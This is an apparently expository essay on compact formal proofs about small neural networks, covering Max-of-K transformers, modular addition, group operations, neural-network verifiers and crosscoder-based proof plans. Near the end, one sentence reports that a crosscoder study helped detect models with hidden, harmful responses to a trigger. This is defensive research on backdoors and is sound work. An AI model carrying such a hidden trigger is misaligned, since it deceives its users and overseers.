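The trick works here because f depends strongly on y and only slightly on x. The bound keeps the large part of f matched to the right value of y and takes the worst case independently only for the small remainder. No step goes through all three variables at once, so with 64 values for each variable, the program handles tables of 4,096 entries instead of listing all 262,144 combinations. The bound is valid for any f and g, but if f varied a lot with x, it could be worse than the bound from separate minima.

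The account of the network's mechanism shows where to apply the trick. The last token hardly affects the attention on the maximum, so the proof can average over last tokens and treat each one's difference from the average as the leftover. The basic sub-cubic proof certifies an accuracy of 0.702 with the trick and 0.349 without it, using about the same amount of computation.

### Replacing a table by its largest piece

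The proofs so far multiply out the weight matrices to get the three large tables, which takes on the order of v²d steps. Because the attention table is nearly rank one, a proof can take fewer steps by calculating the leading part exactly and only bounding the rest.

Softmax depends only on differences between scores, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the shares unchanged. The proof therefore needs a limit on how far two entries in the same row of the leftover can differ. One limit comes from the leftover's largest singular value, σ. The difference between two entries is the row multiplied by a vector with one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so the difference is at most √2·σ.

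That limit applies to any matrix with the same σ and is often too loose. Gross and colleagues get a tighter one from the max row-diff trick. Suppose the leftover is a product AB. Let a be a row of A with entries aₖ, and let the spread of a row of B be its largest entry minus its smallest. The entries of aB differ by at most the sum over k of |aₖ| times the spread of row k of B.

For example, let a = (1, −2) and let B have rows (3, 5) and (1, 2). The rows of B have spreads 2 and 1, so the limit is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. The actual product is (1, 1), whose spread is 0. The limit is too high because it uses the absolute value of −2, which removes the cancellation, but the program can compute the spreads once and reuse them for all 64 rows of A.

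When the proof approximates the attention table and bounds the leftover by its singular value, the certified accuracy is 0.284. The max row-diff trick raises it to 0.675. For the direct table, the trick raises certified accuracy from 0.0000034 (about 57 of 16.8 million sequences) to 0.633.

### The results side by side

The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with v = 64, k = 4 and d = 32. The figures come from the December 2024 revision of the paper by Gross and colleagues. Their companion post has older ones.

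| Proof | How the cost grows | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1)·k·d | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without mean-plus-difference | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.633 | 2¹³ |
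| Low-rank attention and direct path | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.610 | 2¹³ |

The step from brute force to the cubic proof gives by far the best trade-off. It cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the accuracy bound by less than five percentage points. Going from the cubic to the sub-cubic proof cuts the computation by a further factor of 16 and lowers the bound by 25 points.

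The low-rank proofs don't save any computation on a network this small. Approximating the attention table takes about twice as many operations as the basic sub-cubic proof and gives a slightly worse bound. The approximation would reduce the number of operations if the alphabet were much larger than the width, but the copying table would still contribute a v²d term to the total. Gross and colleagues also tried bounding all four weight matrices behind the attention table separately, which lowered the certified accuracy to 0.316.

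The network is right on nearly all of the inputs that the cubic proof fails to certify, so most of the shortfall in the proof's bound comes from its worst-case assumptions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the study, has also estimated the same network's accuracy by roughly following the cubic proof but approximating the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, this estimate is much closer to the true accuracy than the proof's bound is, but it comes without a guarantee.

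The advantage over brute force grows with the length of the input. Gross and colleagues applied the same strategies to another 604 networks, trained on sequences of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. When each number could take 64 values, the cubic proof certified average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% respectively, in under two minutes. Running every sequence of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3, so they had to estimate the true accuracy by sampling. The estimate was about 99.5%.

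### Measuring how much a proof explains

The last column of the table measures understanding by each proof's unexplained dimensionality. This is the number of free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour, assuming that the structure used in the proof is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it treats the network as an arbitrary list of 64 logits for each of 64⁴ inputs, giving 64⁵, or 2³⁰, free parameters. The cubic proof takes the five tables as given, and these have 12,800 entries in total, which is 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two.

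Gross and colleagues find that, across all the proofs, shorter ones leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They call the correlation suggestive but give no coefficient. Nearly all of the range lies between brute force and the other proofs. The sub-cubic proofs in the table differ by only about a factor of two, so they provide little evidence about whether small gains in understanding shorten a proof.

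The researchers compared 102 strategies. Two are brute force and the cubic proof. Each of the other 100 combines one of ten ways of bounding the leftover in the attention table with one of five ways of handling the direct path, either with or without the mean-plus-difference trick.

The paper also tests whether a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound when the proof's length stays the same. The 151 networks differ in how close their attention table is to rank one, measured by the ratio of its first singular value to its second. For the strategy that bounds the leftover by its singular value, an increase of 100 in this ratio goes with an increase of about 0.02 in tightness. The ratio accounts for about 41% of the variation in tightness between networks (R² = 0.41), the clearest trend among the strategies. For longer sequences or a larger alphabet, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

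Some relation of this kind follows from that strategy, because a smaller leftover singular value directly lowers the error bound. The amount of variation that remains is more informative. A network can have a nearly rank-one attention table and still get a poor bound, because the copying table and the direct path also affect the margins.

Among proofs of similar length, a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. Across all the strategies, however, the proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are pooled. It arises here because researchers also use more understanding to write much shorter proofs, which discard more detail about the network. The mean-plus-difference comparison is a fairer measure of the effect of understanding, because the bound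 doubles while the proof length hardly changes.

Comparing strategies can also reveal something about the network. For instance, replacing every row of the direct table with the average row has little effect on the bound, which shows that the direct path contributes almost the same amount whatever the last token is.

### Limits of the study

The copying table is the largest piece that the researchers could not compress. They know what it does, but not how the weights do it in enough detail to avoid multiplying them out. The attention table has one dominant direction, which a rank-one piece captures. Copying has to keep 64 numbers distinct, so no single direction can represent it. The network passes those numbers through vectors of width 32, so its copying table has rank at most 32 and can only approximate an exact copying table, which has equal entries on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere, and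 rank 64. A short proof would need a reason why the diagonal entry is still the largest in most rows.

The network is also much simpler than a language model. It has no layers that apply a non-linear function to each unit, and no normalisation steps to rescale the vectors between layers. Softmax is its only non-linear operation, and the convexity argument depends on softmax forming a weighted average. The argument also applies to other tasks in which a network retrieves one element from a sequence, but a layer of non-linear units would need a different argument.

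A uniform distribution over all sequences also makes counting simple, and "the largest number" exactly defines the right answer. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that even in this setting, the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the network. The proofs established how much accuracy the existing explanation could guarantee.

Later compact proofs have covered networks trained on modular addition (addition in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock) and on the more general operations of mathematical groups. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* reports that these proofs also gave useful bounds and that more detailed explanations again improved them. People wrote all these earlier proofs by hand, including those for the Max-of-K network, which the paper identifies as the main bottleneck for larger models. For Max-of-K, they had to prove a theorem about the worst order of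 four tokens and decide which of the five tables could safely take their worst values separately.

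## Why small unexplained terms can make the bound useless

In the Max-of-K network, the rank-one part of the attention table accounts for nearly all of the network's attention. The rest hardly affects the answers, but it can make the bound useless if the proof avoids multiplying out the weights.

The attention table is the product of four smaller matrices. The first turns the last token into a vector of 32 numbers, the fourth does the same for the token that receives attention, and the second and third are 32 × 32. Gross and colleagues take two rank-one pieces out of each outer matrix and one out of each inner matrix, which leaves a small remainder in each. Expanding the product gives 36 terms. In 35 of them at least one factor has rank one, so they take little computation. The remaining term is the product of the four remainders, and the proof has to bound it.

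As in the earlier low-rank proofs, the relevant quantity is the largest difference between two entries in the same row of this product. In the network studied in detail, it is about 1.85. On the same scale, the explained part of the score rises by about 7 for each unit increase in the number. (The network later divides all scores by √32, which turns 7 into the 1.24 given earlier.) The leftover can therefore change the difference between two scores by only about a quarter as much as a unit increase in the number does.

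A proof that doesn't multiply out all four remainders gets a much larger figure. In the table, v is 64 and d is 32.

| Method | Bound on the difference | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four remainders | 1.85 (exact) | v²d |
| Multiply until two matrices are left, then use the max row-diff trick | 7.94 | vd² |
| Largest singular value of the whole product | 10.7 | vd² |
| Largest singular value of each remainder, multiplied together | 43 | vd² |
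| Max row-diff trick, repeated through all four | 97 | vd |
| Frobenius norm of each remainder, multiplied together | 2,732 | vd |

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is never smaller than the largest singular value, and a program can compute it in one pass through the matrix.

With a bound of 43, the proof must allow for an error as large as six steps of attention, so it cannot rule out that 34 gets as much attention as 40. With a bound of 97, it cannot rule out that 27 gets as much attention as 40. With a bound of 2,732, it cannot even establish that 63 gets more attention than 0.

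In proofs that approximate both the attention table and the direct path, replacing the two-matrix bound with the repeated trick therefore lowers this network's certified accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%. In their main text, Gross and colleagues describe the result of bounding the four errors separately as trivial, though 29.3% is far above the 1.6% that guessing would achieve.

### Four matrices of random signs

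The same thing happens with matrices whose entries differ only by random signs. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each entry of four 64 × 64 matrices is 1/8 or −1/8. Each entry of their product is then a sum over 64³ = 262,144 paths through the matrices, and each path contributes plus or minus (1/8)⁴ = 1/4,096.

A sum of n terms with random signs is typically about √n times as large as one term. Here √n is 512, so a typical entry of the product is about 512/4,096 = 0.125. The largest of the 4,096 entries is usually around 0.5.

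If we add up absolute values instead, the bound is 262,144/4,096 = 64. We can't get a better bound from the sizes alone, because every entry would be exactly 64 if every sign were positive.

Singular values give a different bound. Each of these matrices has a largest singular value, or spectral norm, of about 2, so the product of all four can stretch a vector by a factor of at most about 2⁴ = 16, and no entry of the product can exceed that. Every row of the first matrix and every column of the last has length 1, so only the two middle matrices need the factor of 2, and the bound falls to about 4.

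That is still eight times the largest entry. Each matrix stretches one direction by 2 but a typical direction by only about 1. A vector would grow 16-fold only if it left each matrix pointing in the direction that the next one stretches most. In 64 dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so this practically never happens by chance. But a norm contains no information about direction, so the bound has to allow for 16-fold growth.

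The bounds get worse as the chain gets longer, while a typical entry stays the same size:

| Matrices in the chain | Typical entry | Product of norms | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 16 | 64 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 256 | 262,144 |

The contraction theorem avoided this because its factor was below 1. Here, each extra matrix eventually multiplies the worst case by 2 or 8 but leaves the typical size unchanged.

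### When multiplying out stops working

Adding absolute values takes little work. A program can take the largest entry in each row of the last matrix and carry these 64 numbers back through the other three, which needs about 12,000 multiplications, compared with about 786,000 for computing the product exactly. Finding the singular values of four square matrices takes at least as much work as computing the exact product, so the norm bound saves no work in this example.

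It does save work for the Max-of-K network, whose outer matrices are narrow, but even there it requires a full singular value decomposition. The Frobenius norm is the only bound on the largest singular value Gross and colleagues know of that always holds and takes less time to verify. It is 8 for each of the random matrices, which gives a bound of 4,096 for their product, worse than adding absolute values. Randomised estimates are faster but leave some chance of error.

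In their interview, Filan asked Gross why one wouldn't simply multiply out the matrices, and Gross agreed that this is feasible even for large models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and vectors of 1,000 numbers, it would take about 2.5 × 10¹² multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in seconds.

The difficulty begins when non-linear steps separate the matrices. Suppose that after each of the first three matrices, 64 units replace negative numbers with zero. For any one input, we could delete the units that output zero and multiply out what remains. But another input can switch off a different set of units and give a different product, so no single table describes the network. Each layer has up to 2⁶⁴ such sets, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and three layers have up to 2¹⁹² combinations. Gross agreed with Filan that covering every combination amounts to running the network on every input.

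### How general verifiers compute bounds

Verification programs deal with non-linear units without any explanation of how the network works. They mostly combine interval propagation, linear relaxation, and branch and bound. A network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two units is enough to show all three. Let relu(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5).

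The true range of f is from 0 to 0.5. Suppose we want to prove that f never falls below −0.1.

Interval propagation applies interval arithmetic one layer at a time. The first unit's output lies in [0, 1] and the second's in [0, 0.5], so f lies in [−0.5, 1]. This interval is too wide, because f could reach −0.5 only if x were 0 or less in the first unit and 1 in the second.

Linear relaxation preserves the dependence on x by enclosing each unit between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, relu(x) is at least x/4, and relu(x − 0.5) is at most (x + 1)/4. Therefore f is at least x/4 − (x + 1)/4 = −0.25. The x terms cancel, but the bound is still below −0.1. It also depends on the lower line chosen for relu(x). Any slope from 0 to 1 is valid, but a slope of 0 would give a bound of only −0.5.

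Branch and bound, which also appeared in the discharging proofs, splits the problem into cases. When x is negative, both units output 0, so f is 0. When x is between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs exactly x and the second is never above x/2, so f is at least x/2, which is not negative. One split proves the property here, but larger networks can need many more splits, and each additional unit split can double the number of cases.

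These methods give different bounds for the four random matrices. If each of 64 inputs can vary between −1 and 1, interval propagation multiplies the range by 8 at every matrix and bounds the final outputs between −4,096 and 4,096. The true limit for a typical output is about 6.4. Linear relaxation finds this limit exactly because it expresses the output in terms of the original inputs, which for purely linear layers has the same effect as multiplying the matrices together.

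Linear relaxation loses precision only at units that could be either on or off. The gap between the two lines at each of these units introduces a new error, and the method treats the errors of different units as unrelated. If the next layer adds 64 errors of equal size with weights of 1/8 or −1/8, the total can reach eight times a single error, whereas with random signs it would be about the size of one. So errors compound in a deep network even with this method, unless the region is small enough to fix most units as on or off, or the program has enough computing time to split the rest into separate cases.

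### What verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how 13 programs performed on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds, and uses information from each split when it recomputes them. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI tool Claude Code.

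Two simpler entrants suggest what each method contributes. Agate used intervals and split the input ranges. SuperSimple used linear relaxation with adjusted slopes but no splitting. One benchmark uses small five-input networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and 139 of its properties are true. SuperSimple proved 54 of them, Agate proved 85, and five programs that combine tighter bounds with splitting proved all 139. On a set of image classifiers with at least 784 inputs each, SuperSimple proved 21 of the 25 properties that the winner proved, and Agate proved none. Splitting input ranges helps little when there are hundreds of inputs. The comparison is only approximate because Agate was an early version and SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

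These are some of the winner's results:

| Networks | Weights | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | The label is right throughout a box around a sentence's paraphrases | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice follows set rules in given situations | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid predictors | 4,000–680,000 | Violations of the grid's limits stay within a tolerance | 68 of 69 |
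| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives small pixel changes | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The label survives small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small pixel changes | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the vision transformers, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change. The transformers have two or three layers, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with a simpler one. The designers also left out properties that a basic linear relaxation could prove, so the 123 successes are all on harder cases. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark has almost no false properties, so it might not reveal whether a program wrongly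 reports proofs.

Hard cases remain even among networks trained to be easy to verify. With up to 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 properties undecided across six such image classifiers. For one of the six, it left 14% undecided.

Most of these properties cover a small region around one input or a space with only a few dimensions. A theorem about a language model's average performance would have to cover far more. An explanation of the model can reduce the number of cases, but the proof still has to propagate errors. Gross told Filan that even a proof based on an automatically learned description of a model's features has to carry a small ball of possible errors through the whole network.

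### Is the leftover really noise?

Gross and colleagues tested whether the leftover is random, as assumed so far, on the Max-of-K network they had studied in detail. The entries of the four remainders roughly follow a normal distribution. They replaced these entries with random values from the same distribution, multiplied the matrices out, and repeated this 100 times. The largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The trained network's value was 1.85, about four standard deviations higher, so its leftover is not pure noise.

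Part of the pattern is visible in the product, where errors tend to be larger when both numbers are large. The researchers suggest that this comes from the training data. When the maximum is large, the next-largest number is more likely to be well below it, so an error in attention does less harm and training puts less pressure on the model to correct it.

Nearly all of the bound's excess, though, comes from the bounding method rather than this structure. The true value is only about 40% above the random average, while the product of norms is 23 times the true value.

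In other small networks, particularly ones trained on modular addition, the same researchers found signs that the unexplained part was often more than noise, although they describe the evidence as very preliminary. A shorter proof usually has to treat more of the network as noise. When they randomised everything that a proof treated as noise, the results got much worse as the proofs got shorter, much as the proven bounds did. Randomising true noise should do little damage, so the shorter proofs were probably discarding real structure. The researchers found only a narrow range of explanations that left out nothing but noise and still did not yield a good bound.

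If that holds more widely, a poor bound usually means that the explanation has missed something the network uses. For the remaining cases, however, the paper suggests that there is often no short, understandable reason why random errors fail to compound across layers.

### Why it is hard to prove that there is no pattern

Claiming that some numbers contain no structure rules out every possible pattern, but any one test checks for only a few. Testing each matrix separately also misses relationships between matrices. Suppose the chain is M, Mᵀ, M, Mᵀ, where M is one of the random-sign matrices above and Mᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. Each matrix on its own is exactly as random as before, with the same spread of entries and the same norm. But the most stretched output of each matrix now lies along the direction the next one stretches most, so the product stretches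 one direction by the full 16. Its diagonal entries are about 2, which is 16 times the typical entry for unrelated matrices.

Real networks contain relations of this kind. In the Max-of-K network, the two outer matrices of the attention table come from the same table of token vectors, with different position terms added. Training also adjusts all the matrices together, so we cannot assume their remainders are independent.

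Another source of apparent noise in large networks is that they represent many features as directions in the same space, so a feature that matters to one mechanism is noise to another. Random directions in a high-dimensional space nearly always overlap very little, but the obvious way to prove that a particular set does is to check every pair, and 10,000 directions make about 50 million pairs. Gross told Filan that a much faster check for arbitrary directions would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

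Proving that the overlaps between features are small may not be enough. Suppose that 100 features of strength 1 are active at once and that each pair overlaps by 0.03. The other 99 typically disturb a given feature by about 0.3 in total, but in the worst case by about 3, which is three times the feature's own strength. There is no formula like Helfgott's to prove that the disturbances cancel.

A hidden pattern could also do harm while barely changing average accuracy. Suppose the leftover in the attention table made the network attend to 12 whenever the last number was 50. Only about 0.07% of sequences end in 50 and contain 12, which is less than the 0.08% that these networks get wrong on average. A test on 1,000 random sequences would include no such case about half the time. In the Max-of-K network, anyone can multiply out the table and look for a large entry, but a network with non-linear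 layers in between has no single table to inspect.

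## Making the unexplained part smaller: more explanation or retraining

When the bound on a remainder is too weak, researchers can try to make the remainder itself smaller, either by explaining more of the network or by retraining it so that less of it needs explaining.

Layers of non-linear units are the obvious place to look for more explanation. The Max-of-K network had no such layers, and they stop a program from simply multiplying out the weights. Two studies have analysed such a layer closely enough to prove something about it.

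### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers trained on modular addition. The networks add two numbers from 0 to 58, and the sum wraps around to 0 at 59. They give equal attention to both numbers, so their only non-linear step is a layer of 512 neurons that apply relu. The trained networks are right on all 3,481 possible pairs.

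Earlier researchers had learned what this layer does, but only by running it on every pair of numbers. The network places the two numbers on a circle and averages their points. On an ordinary clock, 3 is at 90 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees, so the averaged point is at 120 degrees. The sum, 8, is at 240 degrees, so the layer has to double the angle.

This works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, because their average is the centre, which has no direction. The network therefore uses several circles. On a circle of frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves it k/59 of a full turn. The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on at least one of the others.

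Yip and colleagues explained how the layer doubles the angle. Most neurons work mainly with one circle. A neuron's input weights define an angle φ on that circle, and its output weights define an angle very close to 2φ. Let s be the direction of the averaged point, and let t be the angle of a possible answer. The neuron then adds to that answer's logit an amount proportional to

relu(cos(s + φ)) · cos(t + 2φ).

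The neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions approximates an integral:

∫ relu(cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2s − t), with φ running from −π to π.

The right side is largest when t = 2s, the angle of the correct sum. Each neuron supplies one strip of the area under the curve. The strip's height is the curve's value at the neuron's angle, and its width comes from the size of the neuron's weights.

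### Bounding the error of the strips

The remainder is now an error in numerical integration, which calculus can bound. Yip and colleagues write relu(z) as z/2 + |z|/2. The z/2 part is linear, so a program can tabulate its effect for each number separately. The |z| part gives a curve whose slope is never steeper than 2, for any two numbers and any possible answer. The area of a strip of width w centred on its neuron's angle therefore differs from the true area by at most w²/2.

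With 100 equal strips, each about 0.063 wide, the total error is at most 0.2. The integral of this curve has an average size of about 0.85, so the error would be at most 23% of the signal. The trained network's strips are uneven, and many are not centred on their neurons' angles, so the proven bounds are weaker:

| Frequency | Actual error | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
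| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The bounds also allow for output angles that are not exactly double the input angles. A bound of 100% or more would be vacuous, because a layer that output nothing would also meet it.

One calculation covers every pair of numbers and every possible answer. It takes a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons, and the whole check is linear in the size of the layer. Running the layer on every pair instead would take 3,481 full passes through its weights.

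The proven bounds are still 11 to 16 times the actual errors. Where one strip overestimates the area and its neighbour underestimates it, the errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues did not know how to compute this effect efficiently. Gross, who worked on the study, told Filan that the bound is weak because the team knows which angles the network uses but not why those angles approximate the integral so well.

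The theorem also covers only this layer's output and does not bound the network's accuracy. On any one circle, the nearest wrong answer is 1/59 of a turn from the right one and scores cos(2π/59), or 99.4%, as high. If all four circles count equally, the highest-scoring wrong answer scores about 47% as high as the right one. A proof of accuracy would have to compare the errors on all the circles with the gap between those two scores.

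Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks to see whether the explanation holds more widely. In 100 of them, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. These 100 networks used 358 circles in total, and all the measured errors were small on 295 of the circles. For those circles, the median bound on the integration error was 47% of the signal.

They also found that part of the apparent noise was useful. Most neurons respond weakly to a second frequency, usually twice their main one. This extra response helps the right answer most when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the main circle, where averaging works badly. Removing these small terms would have made the network less robust.

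### A symmetry that covers every input

A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks on this group in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Each network receives two rearrangements and has to name the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 14,400 (120²) possible inputs. The networks have one layer of ReLU neurons and no attention.

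Two earlier teams had proposed different explanations of such networks, and Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. In the simplest case, the weights contain five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and rearranging the five objects rearranges the vectors in the same way. (For four objects, the vectors would point to the corners of a tetrahedron.) Each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors has its own neuron or set of neurons, and all the pairs are weighted equally.

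Suppose a network has exactly this structure. Changing an input then only changes which neurons do which part of the calculation. Because all 25 pairs are present with equal weight, the total stays the same as long as we change the possible answer to match. The right answer therefore leads by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs, and a program can find that margin by running the network once.

Gross told Filan that this is in some sense the same symmetry as in modular addition, where an integral around a full circle does not depend on the starting point. The finding about modular addition inspired the work on groups.

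A trained network only approximates this structure, so the proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that has the structure exactly, using a description of the trained network's neurons.
2. Run the idealised network once to find its margin.
3. For each input, bound how far the trained network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible loss.

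As with the guess R in Rump's matrix test, we do not have to trust the description of the neurons, because the program checks that it has the required symmetry and measures how well it fits.

For the third step, let n be the list of neuron outputs in the trained network, and let u be the weights that turn them into one answer's logit. Let n′ and u′ be the same quantities in the idealised network. Then

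u·n − u′·n′ = (u − u′)·n + u′·(n − n′).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, each product on the right is at most the product of the two lengths. For example, if u − u′ has length 0.1, n has length 10, u′ has length 2 and n − n′ has length 0.5, the logit can differ by at most 1 + 1 = 2. If this holds for every answer, the right answer could lose 2 and a wrong one could gain 2, so a margin of 5 would be enough. (A constant added to each logit needs a small extra term.)

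The program finds the greatest lengths of u − u′ and u′ over all 120 answers once and reuses them for every input, so it doesn't have to calculate all 120 logits each time. The work grows with the square of the group's size, compared with the cube for brute force. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, and brute force took 2.20 seconds.

### Useful bounds for about half the networks

The bound was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and a vacuous 0% for about half. Brute force gave an average accuracy of 100%, so the networks with vacuous bounds were accurate too.

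Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the explanation. In some, a vector that should have been the same for all the relevant neurons varied between them. In others, some of the 25 pairs were missing. Either fault breaks the symmetry argument. The average bound was 91.7% for the 55 networks that did fit and 50.4% for all 100. Since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%, the other 45 contributed essentially nothing to the overall average.

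A proof based on one of the earlier explanations gave a vacuous bound for every network. Wu and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because they may have used needlessly pessimistic assumptions in the proof. The experiments that seemed to support the explanation were not decisive either. The explanation depends on subgroups, but Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction when they repeated the experiments on addition modulo 53, a group whose only smaller subgroup is the trivial one.

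### The step that all three studies share

Gross told Filan that the work of bounding the difference between the explanation and the real network was "exactly the same" in the Max-of-K, modular addition and group studies. He had expected the Max-of-K methods to be specific to that task, but now thinks they apply to nearly any network that multiplies matrices and picks the answer with the largest logit.

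Each proof compares weights with an idealised version and adds up the sizes of the differences, though the bound on strips applies only to modular addition. This step is tedious and gives little insight into the task, so it would help if researchers could write it once and reuse it.

Comparing the idealised network with the trained one also takes up most of the proof. In the group study, finding the margin takes one run of the idealised network, while the comparison needs a calculation for each of the 14,400 inputs.

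### Building proofs from learned features

In 2025 Gross told Filan about a plan to use crosscoders instead of explanations worked out by hand. A crosscoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of features from a model's internal values. It joins the vectors from all the model's layers into one long vector, then learns to rebuild that vector from a few active features.

The proposed proof includes a list of the active features, and their strengths, for every piece of text in a dataset. Making the list is expensive but does not count towards the proof's length. The program that checks the proof uses the list in two places:

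- At the last layer, it converts the features into predictions and calculates how well the model would do if the crosscoder were perfect. This skips all the layers in between.
- At the first layer, it converts the features back into an input and measures how far this is from the real one.

It then has to bound how much that initial error, and any other failure of the crosscoder, can affect the output. Doing this for each text would take as much work as running the model, so the plan is to follow each feature through the model separately and add up the effects. This is valid only if features do not interact.

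Features interact at non-linear units. Suppose one feature sends 3 to a ReLU neuron and another sends −1. Separately, they produce 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but together they produce 2. The interaction is the difference of 1. If the second feature sent 0, there would be no interaction.

Gross proposed bounding the interactions between pairs of features. At each neuron, the proof would treat one feature as the strongest and count the others as errors. These errors are small if most neurons respond to only one of the active features at a time. Where three or more features matter at once, a longer proof could consider them together.

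The work grows with the square of the number of features. With 10,000 features there are about 50 million pairs, and each needs roughly one run of the model, so the method saves work only if the dataset is much larger than that. Gross acknowledged that the method might save nothing over brute force. He also expected the final bounds to be vacuous unless there were nearly as many features as pieces of text.

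The 2026 study of crosscoder interactions confirmed this, as its bound for the whole model was vacuous. The study therefore treated its measure of interaction as the main result. It used the measure to find groups of features with related meanings and, with some early success, to detect unusual behaviour in models with hidden, harmful responses to a trigger. Neither use needs a bound on the whole model.

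### Choosing the explained part with a verifier

Another way to explain a network is to find a circuit, a subset of its components that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by holding the other components constant and checking that the output stays about the same on a sample of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) check a whole region of inputs instead of a sample.

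A copy of the circuit runs beside the full network on the same input. A verifier then tries to prove that their outputs differ by at most a chosen amount δ for every input in the region. If it succeeds, there is a proven limit on the effect of the omitted components, even though nobody has explained them.

Fixing the omitted components at one set of constants is somewhat arbitrary, so Hadad and colleagues also define a stricter guarantee. The circuit must give nearly the same output on chosen inputs when the omitted components take any combination of values that some input in the region can produce. This resembles a pessimal ablation, but it excludes combinations that no input in the region can produce.

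Their simplest search starts with the whole network and goes through the components one at a time, removing a component if the verifier can prove the guarantee without it. The search repeats this until it can remove nothing more, which can take a number of verifier calls proportional to the square of the number of components. A faster search needs a logarithmic number of calls but gives a weaker guarantee about how small the circuit is.

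Even the slower search can keep components that together have no effect, because it tests removing only one at a time. Suppose three components contribute y, x and −x to the output. Removing either x or −x alone changes the output, so the search keeps both, even though removing them together would leave the output unchanged.

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on vision networks with the verifier α,β-CROWN. Their circuits came with proofs, whereas circuits chosen by sampling could stop matching the network after even tiny changes to the inputs. The method leaves the network unchanged, but its guarantee covers only regions around particular images, and every step depends on a verifier that can handle the network. The method also does not explain how the remaining circuit works.

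### Training away the remainder

Gross does not expect proofs about today's large models, left unchanged, to be more compact than running the model on nearly every input and merging a few very similar cases. He told Filan that he sees no fundamental obstacle to compact proofs if developers are willing to change the model, though the work would be hard. He suggested doing this for uses where mistakes are so harmful that a proof is worth the effort.

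The simplest change is to suppress terms that do nothing. Gross was advising projects that tried to do this by fine-tuning, or further training an existing network. The gain can be large when a bound multiplies several remainders. In the Max-of-K network, multiplying the norms of four remainders gave a bound of 43 on the attention error. If fine-tuning halved each remainder, the bound would fall by a factor of 16, to about 2.7. The explained score rises by 7 for each unit increase in the number, which is more than this bound, so the proof could again distinguish neighbouring numbers.

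Fine-tuning cannot remove terms that are noise for one mechanism but useful to another. For these, Gross suggested replacing directions that happen to be nearly perpendicular with directions chosen by a rule. One classical rule shows the advantage. Take the prime 1,009 and, for each pair of whole numbers a and b from 0 to 1,008, form the vector with entries

e((an² + bn)/1009)/√1009, for n from 0 to 1,008,

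where e(t) is again the point on the unit circle after t turns. This gives about a million vectors. A formula due to Gauss shows that no two of them overlap by more than 1/√1009, or about 0.03. A program would only have to check that each vector follows the rule, instead of comparing about 500 billion pairs.

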